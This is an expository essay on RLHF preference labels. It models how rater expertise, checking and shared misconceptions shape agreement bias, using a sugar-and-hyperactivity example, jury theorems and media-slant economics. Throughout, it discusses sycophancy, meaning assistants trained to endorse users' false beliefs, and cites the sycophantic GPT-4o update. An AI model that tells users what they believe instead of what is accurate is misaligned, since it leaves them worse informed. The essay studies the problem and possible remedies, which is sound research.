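# Rater expertise, answer verifiability and agreement bias in preference labels

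## Preference labels, agreement bias, and what expertise and checking could change

A preference label records a rater's judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Developers of AI assistants collect many of these labels and train language models on them, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer a rater had picked. An answer that agrees with the user's belief is correct if the belief is true, but leaves the user worse informed if it is false. How often labels reward truth or error should therefore depend on what raters already know and what they can find out.

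### From a pair of answers to a trained assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic built one of the best-known sets of preference labels. A crowdworker typed a message to the model, read two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The team dropped the comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight, however strong the preference was.

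In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI took most of their prompts from customers and had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs. Because the contractors hadn't written the customers' prompts, they had to guess what the customers wanted. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of labels.

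A reward model turns the labels into scores. It is a language model that outputs a single number, r, for any prompt and answer, and developers fit it so that the difference between two numbers predicts the raters' choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean each answer has an even chance of being preferred. If 60% of raters prefer A, the fitted difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fit uses only which answer won. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a label leaves out the reason for the choice, so a reward model can reproduce a flaw in the raters' judgement without making clear where the flaw came from.

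In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. This can turn a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency in the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer optimises. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and 60% of raters prefer A, the trained assistant gives A 60% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 5.

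In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, though OpenAI released several other changes at the same time and could not cleanly separate their effects.

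Preference labels are now one of several tools for training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) discusses them alongside a newer kind of training that uses tasks where a program can verify the result. Labels remain the main tool for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Sycophancy and agreement bias

Sycophancy is a behavior of the assistant, which Shapira and colleagues define as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For example, a user who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change has implied a false belief. They measure sycophancy as the average rate of endorsement across such prompts. A wrong answer to a neutral question does not count, because the prompt contains no belief to endorse. Sharma and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover any unwanted seeking of approval, including flattery.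 The narrower definition has the advantage that sycophancy always involves a factual error.

Agreement bias in preference labels is the extra chance that raters prefer an answer because it agrees with a stated or held belief, with correctness held equal. Suppose 25% of raters prefer a wrong answer to the correct one when the user asks a question neutrally, and 40% do when the user has said they believe the wrong answer. The agreement bias is 15 percentage points, even though most raters still prefer the correct answer.

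Only labels on mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's belief and the other corrects it, can shift the scores of endorsing answers relative to correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that the endorsing answer wins each mixed pair. They prove that, if the formula above describes the raters, endorsing answers get the higher average score exactly when this average is positive. Because log-odds give lopsided pairs a lot of weight, the average can be negative even when most raters prefer the endorsing answer in most pairs. This happens, for example, if 55% of raters choose the endorsing answer in nine pairs and only 2% choose it in a tenth.

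Their figure is the net effect of two preferences, one for agreement and one for accuracy, which favor opposite responses to a false-belief prompt. A group of raters can therefore have a sizeable agreement bias and still reward corrections on balance.

### One pair and four raters

A user writes that sugar makes children hyperactive and asks how long the effect lasts after a birthday party. One answer says an hour or two and recommends water and a proper meal. The other says controlled trials have not found such an effect, suggests the excitement of the party is the more likely cause, and gives much the same advice.

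The correcting answer has the better evidence. *The effect of sugar on behavior or cognition in children. A meta-analysis* (1995) pooled 23 studies in which none of the children, parents or staff knew who had received sugar and who a sweetener. It found no average effect distinguishable from zero for any of 14 types of outcome. *Effects of diets high in sucrose or aspartame* reports no significant differences on any of 39 measures in children described as sensitive to sugar.

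The first case is a rater who knows this research. She takes a few seconds to pick the answer that corrects the user, and she looks nothing up. Her label is right because her belief was already right.

A father who shares the user's belief may pick the endorsing answer because he thinks the correcting answer is wrong, without meaning to flatter anyone. Such beliefs are common. In *Dispelling the Myth*, Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017) asked nearly 3,900 Americans about a closely related statement, that children are less attentive after sugary drinks or snacks. It was accepted by 59% of the general public and 50% of educators. In *The Prevalence of Educational Neuromyths among Hungarian Pre-Service Teachers*, the share was 62.4%.

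A rater with no view still has to choose. He may side with the user out of politeness, click more or less at random, or go by surface cues, meaning features such as a confident tone, fluency or length that anyone can see without knowing whether the answer is correct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored a bare greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Those scores are hard to read as a preference, though confusion about the scale could also explain them. Reward models learn some of these leanings and exaggerate others. The models examined in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) favored agreeable answers about as much as people did, but favored jargon and vagueness considerably more.

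The last rater may look the question up. If she finds the trials, she labels the pair as the expert did. If she is in a hurry, she relies on whatever belief or cue she has. A search could also leave her less sure. She might find *Sugar-sweetened beverage consumption and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms in children and adolescents* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which pooled nine observational studies and found 23% higher odds of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or related symptoms among children who drank more sugary drinks. *Dietary Carbohydrates and ADHD Symptoms* (Panayotova and Hachmeriyan, 2026) reports associations in the same direction in 15 of 16 studies, but adds that the influence may run both ways, since more severe symptoms may lead children to eat worse. *Nutritional Criminology* criticizes the older trials for taking sugar-industry money and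 for using artificial sweeteners as the comparison, since these may affect behaviour too.

None of this supports the user's claim, which is about a burst of hyperactivity after a party, not a disorder associated with a diet. But it does limit what a good correction can say. The 1995 analysis did not rule out a small effect, or an effect in some children, so an answer that declared sugar harmless would go beyond it. A rater needs to know something about trials and observational studies to judge such a correction, and a quick search will not provide that knowledge.

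### Three things that look like agreement

All four raters produce the same kind of record, a winner and a loser. When the answer that endorses the user's claim wins, the rater may have sided with the user, the rater may have chosen the answer that matched their own belief, or the user may have been right. The sugar pair distinguishes these explanations if the user's claim and the rater's belief vary separately.

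| The user says that sugar | The rater believes that sugar | Siding with the user picks | Matching the rater's own belief picks | The accurate answer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| causes hyperactivity | causes it | endorsing | endorsing | correcting |
| causes hyperactivity | does not cause it | endorsing | correcting | correcting |
| does not cause hyperactivity | causes it | endorsing | correcting | endorsing |
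| does not cause hyperactivity | does not cause it | endorsing | endorsing | endorsing |

When a user and a rater share a mistaken belief, nobody can tell from the label whether the rater chose an answer to please the user or because he believed it himself. If the shared belief is true, the rater will choose the accurate answer whatever his motive.

Shapira and colleagues use the term "self-agreement" for raters' preference for answers that match their own beliefs. They conjecture that it does the most damage when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, because the user and the rater then necessarily hold the same beliefs. Anthropic's crowdworkers labeled answers to their own prompts, while OpenAI's contractors mostly did not. Comparing the two datasets can't isolate the effect, because they differ in many other ways.

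A measure of agreement must count warranted agreement separately, or it will treat correct answers as faults. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judge the user's claim before they judge the response. They label claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, with further labels for matters of faith or value and for personal experience that no outsider can establish. Agreement counts against a response only if the claim needed correction or qualification.

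### Expertise and verifiability

An expert rater has tested or professional knowledge of the subject of the answer, and a lay rater does not. A cardiologist is therefore a lay rater when labelling answers about contract law.

Verifiability is how easily a particular rater, with the time and tools allowed, can establish which answer is right. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare answers about common misconceptions and restricted their access to the internet and fact-checking tools, to imitate oversight by people outside their field. The crowdworkers could easily have settled many of those misconceptions with a browser.

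Raters also don't always check when they can. The checking probability, v, is the chance that a rater establishes which answer is right before labelling. Anyone can test a web link with one click, yet Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that did not work. The researchers had told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but had not expected much fact-checking from them. Raters can also feel that they have checked when they haven't. The father in the example may feel that he has verified the sugar effect at a dozen parties. *Complementary and Alternative Therapies for Pediatric Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* reports that mothers who believed in the effect were more likely to rate their child as disruptive after hearing that the child had eaten sugar instead of a placebo.

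Expertise can improve labels in two ways. It can raise prior accuracy (q), the probability that a rater's belief is correct before she reads the answers. In the survey by Macdonald and colleagues, 39% of people who had taken many neuroscience courses accepted the statement about sugar, against 59% of the public. The courses may not explain the whole difference, since people who choose them differ in other ways, and 39% is still a large share. Expertise can also improve checking, because an expert knows where to look, reads an abstract quickly, and sees why a blinded trial bears on the user's claim more directly than a survey of diets.

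A person can have either advantage without the other. Teachers work with children professionally, but half the educators in the survey held the false belief about sugar. A professional fact-checker might have no opinion on the question and still settle it in ten minutes.

### Two rival predictions

On one view, the accuracy of preference labels depends mainly on what raters already believe. Raters prefer answers that fit their beliefs, so when most of those beliefs are true, most of their labels will be right. If everyone in the survey labelled the sugar pair purely by belief, the general public would favour the endorsing answer by 59 to 41, and the reward model would score it 0.36 higher than the correcting answer. People with many neuroscience courses would favour the correcting answer by 61 to 39, and the endorsing answer would score 0.45 lower. Training on the two groups' labels would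 therefore push the assistant in opposite directions, even though both groups label by belief. On this view, better-informed raters will favour true answers more often even if none of them checks anything, so a developer who wants fewer sycophantic answers should recruit knowledgeable raters.

The rival view is that label quality depends mainly on whether raters can check the answers. Raters who cannot establish which answer is right judge by agreement, by how assertive the answer sounds and by how well it reads, and a prior belief gives them little protection against a persuasive answer on a hard question. If this view is right, agreement bias will shrink as v rises, among lay and expert raters alike, and experts will also favour agreement when they are short of time or outside their specialism. A developer should then spend money on time, sources and tools for raters. The two views differ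 most on whether well-informed raters who cannot check answers will give better labels than uninformed raters who have a browser and an afternoon to check them. If checking matters more than prior accuracy, the uninformed raters will give the better labels.

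## When a rater's prior belief is a good guide to the truth

How much a rater's beliefs help or hurt her labels depends on how often they are true, how closely she follows them and how often she checks the answer instead. The small model below illustrates how these quantities combine. Its numbers are not estimates of real raters' behaviour.

### A model of one label

A rater compares two answers, one right and one wrong. With probability v she establishes which is right and labels the pair correctly. Otherwise, with probability m, she picks the answer that fits her prior belief, which is correct with probability q. If m is 1, she always follows her belief when she can't tell which answer is right, and if m is 0.5, her belief makes no difference.

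An unchecked label can come out right in two ways. The rater may hold a true belief and follow it, which has probability qm, or she may hold a false belief and go against it, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − m). Her label is therefore correct with probability

P(correct) = v + (1 − v)[qm + (1 − q)(1 − m)]

Each unit increase in m adds q to the bracket, because the rater more often picks answers that match true beliefs, and subtracts 1 − q, because the rater also more often picks answers that match false ones. The net change is 2q − 1. The bracket applies only when the rater has not checked, so stronger belief-matching changes label accuracy by (1 − v)(2q − 1) per unit of m. This effect is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below it, and it shrinks towards zero as v rises. With v at 0.2, raising m from 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy by 12.8 percentage points for a rater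 whose q is 0.9 and lowers it by 3.2 points for a rater whose q is 0.4.

With m fixed at 0.9, the model gives these chances of a correct label:

| Checking probability | q = 0.9 | q = 0.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.400 |
| v = 0.2 | 0.856 | 0.536 | 0.320 |
| v = 0.8 | 0.964 | 0.884 | 0.080 |

Accurate prior beliefs matter most when answers are hardest to check. The well-informed rater leads the misinformed rater by 32 points at v = 0.2, but by only 8 at v = 0.8. Raising v from 0.2 to 0.8 helps the misinformed rater more, adding 35 points compared with 11 for the well-informed rater.

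The advantage of good beliefs fades more slowly in log-odds, the scale that a reward model uses, than in probabilities. If every rater had a q of 0.9, the right answer's fitted score would exceed the wrong one's by 1.78 at v = 0.2 and by 3.29 at v = 0.8. With a q of 0.4, the margins would be 0.14 and 2.03. The gap between the two groups' margins falls only from 1.64 to 1.26, because log-odds stretch out the probabilities near 1. The misinformed group's labels barely favour the right answer at v = 0.2, but with more checking, at v = 0.8, both groups' labels clearly favour it.

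In the model, a well-informed rater who never checks is right 82% of the time. To do as well, a rater with no idea either way (q = 0.5) needs to settle 64% of pairs by checking, and the misinformed rater needs to settle 69%. Looking things up online is therefore a good substitute for knowledge only if it settles about two pairs in three.

### Which beliefs to count

The accuracy of a person's prior beliefs varies with the kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of jurors who may be right in most cases but wrong more often than not when a lying witness seems honest. Overall competence is an average over kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is, so people can have a high average and still do worse than chance on some kinds.

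The cases that matter for sycophancy are false-belief prompts, which are not a random sample of claims because users tend to be wrong about things that many people get wrong. Raters are likely to share some of these misconceptions. Suppose a rater is right about 94% of ordinary claims, which make up 95% of all claims, but only 14% of popular misconceptions, which make up the rest. Her overall accuracy is 90%. If she never checks and m is 0.9, she will correctly label only 21% of the pairs about misconceptions.

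Macdonald and colleagues' survey of beliefs about the brain has a real split of this kind. Seven of its 32 statements were classic myths, such as that people learn better when taught in their preferred learning style, or that we use only 10% of our brains. The other 25 were mostly factual statements about the brain and learning. The last two columns below show the model's results with q equal to the share of correct responses, v = 0.2 and m = 0.9.

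| Group | Correct on myths | Correct on other statements | Modelled label accuracy, myths | Modelled label accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 32% | 76% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Educators | 44% | 79% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Many neuroscience courses | 54% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.80 |

A developer who screened raters with the 25 other statements would think all three groups well suited to the work. The public and the people with many neuroscience courses differ by only six points on those statements, but by 22 points on the myths. Even "myths" is too broad a category for measuring q, because 86% of the people with many courses rejected the claim about using 10% of the brain, while only 22% rejected the one about preferred learning styles.

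The survey probably exaggerates the split somewhat. All seven myths were false statements, so anyone inclined to answer "true" when unsure looked misinformed, and respondents had no way to say they didn't know. Dekker, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Neuromyths in Education*, gave 242 British and Dutch teachers that option. About a fifth used it for the statement about sugar and attention, while 57% of the British and 55% of the Dutch teachers accepted the statement. The gap between general knowledge and myths remained, with teachers getting about 70% of the general statements right but believing 49% of the myths. *The Persistence of Neuromyths in the Educational Settings*, a systematic review, lists a similar result for 3,451 teachers in Latin America, who averaged 66.7% on general knowledge and believed 50.7% of the myths.

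Dekker and colleagues also found that teachers with more general knowledge of the brain believed slightly more myths. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that interest in the brain may expose teachers to more misinformation, or that teachers who already believe the myths may seek out more reading about it. But in the American survey, people who had taken many neuroscience courses believed fewer myths, and *From neuromyths to neuroscience literacy* reports no significant overall link between general knowledge and accuracy on myths among 142 educators in Chilean special schools. These mixed results make general knowledge a poor stand-in for q. A better way to measure q would be to take false claims from real prompts, mix them with true ones, and ask raters about both before they see any answers.

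### Pooling several raters

A developer can collect several labels for each pair in the hope that individual mistakes cancel out. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes when a majority vote achieves this. If voters make their errors independently and each has the same chance p, above one half, of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches certainty. With many voters, the share of correct votes settles near p, so it is almost always above one half. If p is below one half, that share almost always falls below one half too, and the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong.

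Take five raters who never check, with m at 0.9. If q is 0.9, each is right with probability 0.82, and the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10(0.82)³(0.18)² + 5(0.82)⁴(0.18) + (0.82)⁵ ≈ 0.96

If q is 0.4, each rater is right with probability 0.42 and the majority is right with probability 0.35. With 101 such raters, the majority's probability of being right drops to about 0.05.

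The American survey shows the same effect in both directions. A very large panel of the general public, voting on each statement by belief, would be right on 22 of the 25 statements that were not myths (88%), although its average member is right on 76%. On the myths, it would be right on one of seven (14%), although its average member is right on 32%.

Extra labels help a reward model only in roughly the way that extra voters help a majority vote. If 42% of raters pick the right answer, the model will score the wrong answer higher, and more labels from the same population will only make the estimated scores more precise. Optimisation then makes the wrong answer more common, much as a larger jury would make the wrong verdict more likely. In the idealised training of Shapira and colleagues, an assistant that starts out giving the two answers equally often would give the right one only 17% of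 the time when β is 5.

Whom a developer adds to a panel also matters. A rater who is right 82% of the time does better alone than in a panel with two others who are each right 42% of the time, because the panel's majority is right only 58% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this trade-off between size and average competence as a familiar problem in choosing committees.

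Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) note in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that it often fails for human labels. Even raters who never talk to each other can make the same errors, because they may have read the same magazine articles or heard the same folk wisdom from their parents.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how Condorcet's result changes in such cases. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors adds no new evidence. They prove that jurors' mistakes in reading the evidence cancel out in a large jury, but the chance that the evidence itself is misleading remains. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict therefore approaches only the probability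 that the evidence is not misleading.

Something similar happens if a whole panel has absorbed one common belief about each claim. Suppose the common belief is true for a fraction q of claims, and each rater follows it with probability 0.9. Individual raters are exactly as accurate as before, but the majority is not:

| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Five raters, independent beliefs | 0.96 | 0.35 |
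| Five raters, one common belief | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Very many raters, independent beliefs | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| Very many raters, one common belief | 0.90 | 0.40 |

At q = 0.9, shared beliefs remove about half the advantage that five raters would otherwise have over one. At q = 0.4, they limit the damage, because the panel is still right whenever the shared belief is. They also make agreement among raters misleading, because when the shared belief is false, a majority of the five will vote for the wrong answer 99% of the time. A developer who treats consensus as a sign of quality and drops the pairs on which raters disagree will keep many of those wrong labels.

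Correlated errors can also hide the problem when developers evaluate a model against human labels. Resnick and colleagues give the example of labels that are 90% accurate. A classifier that is always right will match 90% of them, but so can one that is right only 80% of the time, if it reproduces all the raters' mistakes and adds some of its own. By the same arithmetic, a classifier that copied the raters perfectly would score 100%, compared with 90% for one that was always right. An assistant that has learned its raters' misconceptions has this advantage whenever the same population evaluates it.

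Adding raters therefore helps most when their sources of error differ. A developer worried about the sugar myth would gain more from a few people who had never heard of it than from another hundred parents who grew up with it.

### When the rater wrote the prompt

Errors are most closely correlated when users label answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues' author-coupling conjecture is that such labels produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than labels from independent raters do.

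In the model, a person who sincerely states a false belief and then labels the answers has a q of zero for that prompt. Her label is correct with probability v + (1 − v)(1 − m), which is 0.28 when v is 0.2 and m is 0.9. How much a stranger would improve on this depends on how common the misconception is:

- If the stranger comes from the general public in the American survey and the claim is about sugar and attention, q is 0.41 and the label is correct with probability 0.54.
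- If only one person in ten holds the false belief, the stranger's label is correct with probability 0.86.
- For the claim about preferred learning styles, which 93% of the public accepted, the figure is 0.32, hardly better than the author's own.

Separating the two roles should therefore help most with unusual errors, and do little about the misconceptions that nearly everyone has.

Author-coupling need not make labels less accurate overall. In the sugar example, suppose raters do no checking and users hold the same mix of beliefs as the public. Strangers label 43% of pairs correctly whatever the user wrote. Authors also average 43%, labeling 10% correctly when they have stated the myth (59% of cases) and 90% when they have denied it (41%).

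When the authors are the raters, the answer that endorses the user's view wins 90% of the time, whether the user is right or wrong. When strangers are the raters, it wins 57% of the time if the user states the myth and 43% if the user denies it. A reward model fitted to the strangers' labels could learn a mistaken view about sugar. One fitted to the authors' labels could learn to reward agreement with the user, and could do so on every other subject too.

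The zero is an extreme value. Crowdworkers paid to hold conversations may type things they don't believe, perhaps to see whether the assistant will correct them, and a user who asks about a belief may already doubt it. Authors might also check more often than strangers, since they may need the answer.

Raters may instead side with the user to be supportive or to save embarrassment, as Shapira and colleagues also suggest. A stranger can do this as easily as an author, so if this motive accounts for most agreement bias, having strangers do the labeling will change little.

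Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and nobody seems to have tested it directly yet. The nearest evidence is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of three datasets, in which they scored how agreeable each answer was. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries.

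This ordering fits the conjecture. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that at least ten annotators labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so most of those labels must come from people who had not written the prompt. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only undeserved agreement with the user's claim, the order was similar but the numbers were much smaller, at 2.3 points for Anthropic's dataset, 2.0 for Chatbot Arena and 0.1 for Community Alignment.

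This is little more than a hint, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Subject matter might explain the result. About 92% of the examples that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed from Anthropic's dataset involved factual claims, compared with 59% of those from Community Alignment. Community Alignment's developers also deliberately generated answers that expressed different values, so annotators may have had a basis for choosing other than agreement. The two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of the dataset's pairs. Language does not seem to be the reason, since the difference in agreeableness was only 0.7 points in the English part of Community Alignment.

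Community Alignment could support a better test, because its annotators labelled answers to both their own prompts and prompts the researchers supplied. Comparing the same people's labels on both kinds of prompt would control for differences between annotators, but not between prompts. The cleanest experiment would have prompt authors and strangers label the same pairs after recording their beliefs. If raters favour an answer because it matches their own belief, strangers who share the author's false belief should favour the endorsing answer about as often as the author does, and strangers who don't share it should favour it much less.

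### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out politeness and the wish to please. Suppose a fifth of raters pick the endorsing answer to a false-belief prompt even when they know it is wrong. This multiplies the chance of a correct label by 0.8, so the well-informed rater's 0.856 falls to 0.685. More expertise or checking will not raise accuracy above 0.8, because these raters already know the right answer. Clearer instructions about what to reward might help.

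The model also treats checking as unrelated to belief, but a person who is sure of something may see no reason to look it up. The rater with a q of 0.4 and a v of 0.2 gives correct labels 53.6% of the time. If raters like her check half the time when their belief is true and never when it is false, the average checking probability is still 0.2, but only 44% of labels are correct, because they check only when their belief is already true. A developer who measured only how often raters looked things up would miss this drop in accuracy.

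Some raters have no prior belief, like the teachers who answered "don't know" about sugar. Setting q to 0.5 treats them as guessing at random. If they judge by surface cues instead, their mistakes will all favour whichever answer is more fluent or confident, and pooling more such raters will not cancel those mistakes.

Finally, q describes what a rater believes before reading the answers, and the answers may change her mind. A good correction can persuade raters who started out wrong, which would make their labels better than the model predicts. But a well-written error can also mislead raters who started out right. If it misleads a third of them, a group with a q of 0.9 will label as if its q were 0.6, and at v = 0.2 its accuracy will fall from 0.856 to 0.664.

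## How the chance of being checked changes what agreement earns

The label model in the last section took both answers as given, but raters' habits also shape the answers that an assistant learns to write. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) studied a similar problem in *Media Bias and Reputation*. They asked why a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy would slant its reports towards what its readers already believe. The readers in their model want only the truth, but they end up rewarding agreement when they cannot find out who was right.

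### Why an agreeing source looks better informed

A question has two possible answers, R and L. A reader thinks R is true with probability θ, which is above one half. She does not know whether her newspaper is high-quality or normal. A high-quality newspaper always knows the answer and reports it. A normal newspaper has evidence that points to the right answer with probability π, and it can report either what the evidence shows or the opposite. After the report, the reader learns the right answer with probability μ. She then judges how likely the newspaper is to be high-quality, and the newspaper profits from a good reputation.

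Suppose θ is 0.8, π is 0.9, and normal newspapers report their evidence honestly. Over 100 such questions, a high-quality newspaper reports R 80 times and L 20 times. A normal one reports R 74 times and L 26 times, because it mistakes eight true Rs for Ls and only two true Ls for Rs. A report of L is a mild sign of a normal newspaper. A reader who starts out giving the newspaper an even chance of being high-quality should raise that to 52% after reading R and lower it to 43% after reading L. She is right to do this because, if R really is true 80% of the time, a source that contradicts her is more likely than usual to have made a mistake.

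### How far the slant goes

A normal newspaper can therefore gain by turning some of its Ls into Rs. It can't turn all of them, because then only high-quality newspapers would ever report L, and an L would prove quality. If the truth never comes out, the process settles where both reports earn the same reputation. For that, the normal newspaper must report R exactly as often as a high-quality one, or 80 times in 100. It needs six more Rs and has 26 Ls to take them from, so it misreports 6/26 of its contrary evidence, or about 23%. In general, a normal newspaper whose evidence points to L reports R with probability

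(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

Without feedback, the model also allows less informative outcomes, including one in which normal newspapers ignore their evidence. Gentzkow and Shapiro focus on the more informative outcome because the model has only one outcome when there is any chance μ, however small, of the truth coming out, and that outcome approaches the more informative one as μ falls to zero.

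If the truth always comes out, a newspaper that contradicts it reveals that it is normal. Its best plan is therefore to report the answer it thinks more likely, which is the one its evidence supports. Between these extremes, Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that the slant falls as μ rises and disappears once μ passes a threshold less than 1.

The table below sets π to 0.9 in the model, so an honest normal newspaper would be right 90% of the time. The middle columns assume no feedback. The last column shows how large μ must be to make the newspaper honest. It assumes that the reader starts with even odds on the newspaper's quality, that the newspaper shares her prior, and that profits rise in proportion to reputation.

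| Reader's confidence in R (θ) | Contrary evidence misreported | Accuracy when the truth is L | Feedback needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5% | 86% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 79% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 69% | 29% |

Most of the harm falls on readers who are wrong. At θ = 0.8, the newspaper's overall accuracy drops only from 90% to 88%, but it drops to 69% on questions where the reader's leaning is mistaken, which correspond to false-belief prompts.

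Even a modest chance of feedback can stop the newspaper from misreporting. At θ = 0.8, it misreports 23% of contrary evidence when μ, the chance of feedback, is zero, 16% when μ is 0.1, 9% when it is 0.2, and none when it is 0.3. Agreement raises the newspaper's reputation by only a few points, while being caught in an error destroys that reputation.

### Firmer beliefs and stronger pressure

The same result complicates the case for expert raters, because experts tend to be more confident as well as more accurate. Suppose one reader is 60% sure of her answers and right 60% of the time, and another is 80% sure and right 80% of the time. Over 100 questions with no feedback, a normal newspaper withholds a correct contradiction from the first reader less than twice and from the second about four times. The second reader is wrong half as often, but this is outweighed because the newspaper misreports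 nearly five times as large a share of its contrary evidence to her.

Without checking, expertise therefore changes the direction of the slant but does not necessarily reduce it. A reader who knows the trials on sugar pulls the newspaper towards reporting that sugar does not cause hyperactivity. If she is equally sure of an outdated claim, she pulls just as hard towards that error. θ measures how sure a reader is, while q, in the label model, measures how often she is right, so an overconfident lay reader can pull as hard as an expert and still be wrong as often as other lay readers.

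The effect occurs only when the reader's confidence in R is lower than the reliability of the newspaper's evidence. If she is 95% sure with good reason and the evidence is only 90% reliable, R remains the better guess even after evidence for L, so agreeing with her is honest. Better-informed sources also slant less. With no feedback and θ at 0.8, raising π from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts misreporting from 23% to 13%. As π approaches 1, any positive chance of feedback is enough to remove the slant. By this logic, a more knowledgeable assistant should face less pressure to agree.

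Gentzkow and Shapiro also consider readers who disagree with one another. A newspaper with equal numbers of readers leaning each way gains nothing by slanting, so it reports honestly. If the two groups choose different newspapers, each newspaper can slant towards its own readers. An assistant with a varied public is closer to the second case, because users often reveal their views in their prompts and the assistant can give each user a different answer. Recruiting raters with a mix of opinions may therefore stop an assistant from leaning towards one side of a question without stopping it from agreeing with whoever asks.

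### Yes men

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes a similar pressure inside firms. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic set-up. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine, and pays a worker to investigate. She will never learn the true number and has only a rough estimate of her own, so she pays the worker according to how close his answer is to that estimate.

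This works well as long as the worker knows nothing about her estimate. If her errors are as likely to be too high as too low, his best guess at the true number is also his best guess at hers. But if his tests point to 100 and he hears that she favours 120, he will earn more by reporting a number closer to 120. He also has reason to spend time finding out what she thinks instead of running tests.

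The boss should therefore keep her opinion to herself until the worker has reported. *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses of yes men usually make their views plain. Users who write false-belief prompts also state or imply their view before the assistant answers. If the rater shares or defers to that view, the assistant has been told what the boss thinks. A neutral question gives the assistant much less to conform to, though it may still be able to guess what most people believe.

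Prendergast concludes that firms may do better without incentive pay, because it makes workers' reports less honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a suitably designed contract can avoid this trade-off, inducing a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Whether a worker reports honestly therefore depends on how the reward is designed as well as on what the boss knows.

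Preference labels record only which answer won, so they resemble a contest more than a contract. Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, studied employees who compete for promotion. They found that employees conform when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards, which corresponds to a high θ and a low μ. One of their remedies is to have a committee judge the employees, which reduces the influence of any single supervisor's opinion. A committee of raters would likewise reduce the effect of one person's odd beliefs, but not of a misconception that all its members share.

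### Forecasters whose errors soon show

To test the prediction about feedback, Gentzkow and Shapiro looked at reporting that people can soon check. Weather forecasts are an extreme case. People have strong expectations about the weather, and most would doubt a forecaster who predicted July snow in New Mexico, but by the next day everyone knows whether the forecast was right. In the studies Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, when forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time, and their temperature ranges were nearly as reliable as claimed.

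People act on weather forecasts, so they may value accuracy more there than in politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore turned to American football, where readers care a lot about the result but most have little at stake. They analysed the *New York Times* sports editors' picks from 1994 to 2000, adjusting for the betting odds. If the editors were pleasing local readers, they should have favoured both New York teams. They picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often. A similar analysis found that *Boston Globe* columnists favoured the local team somewhat more than the average team, but favoured at least one other team more.

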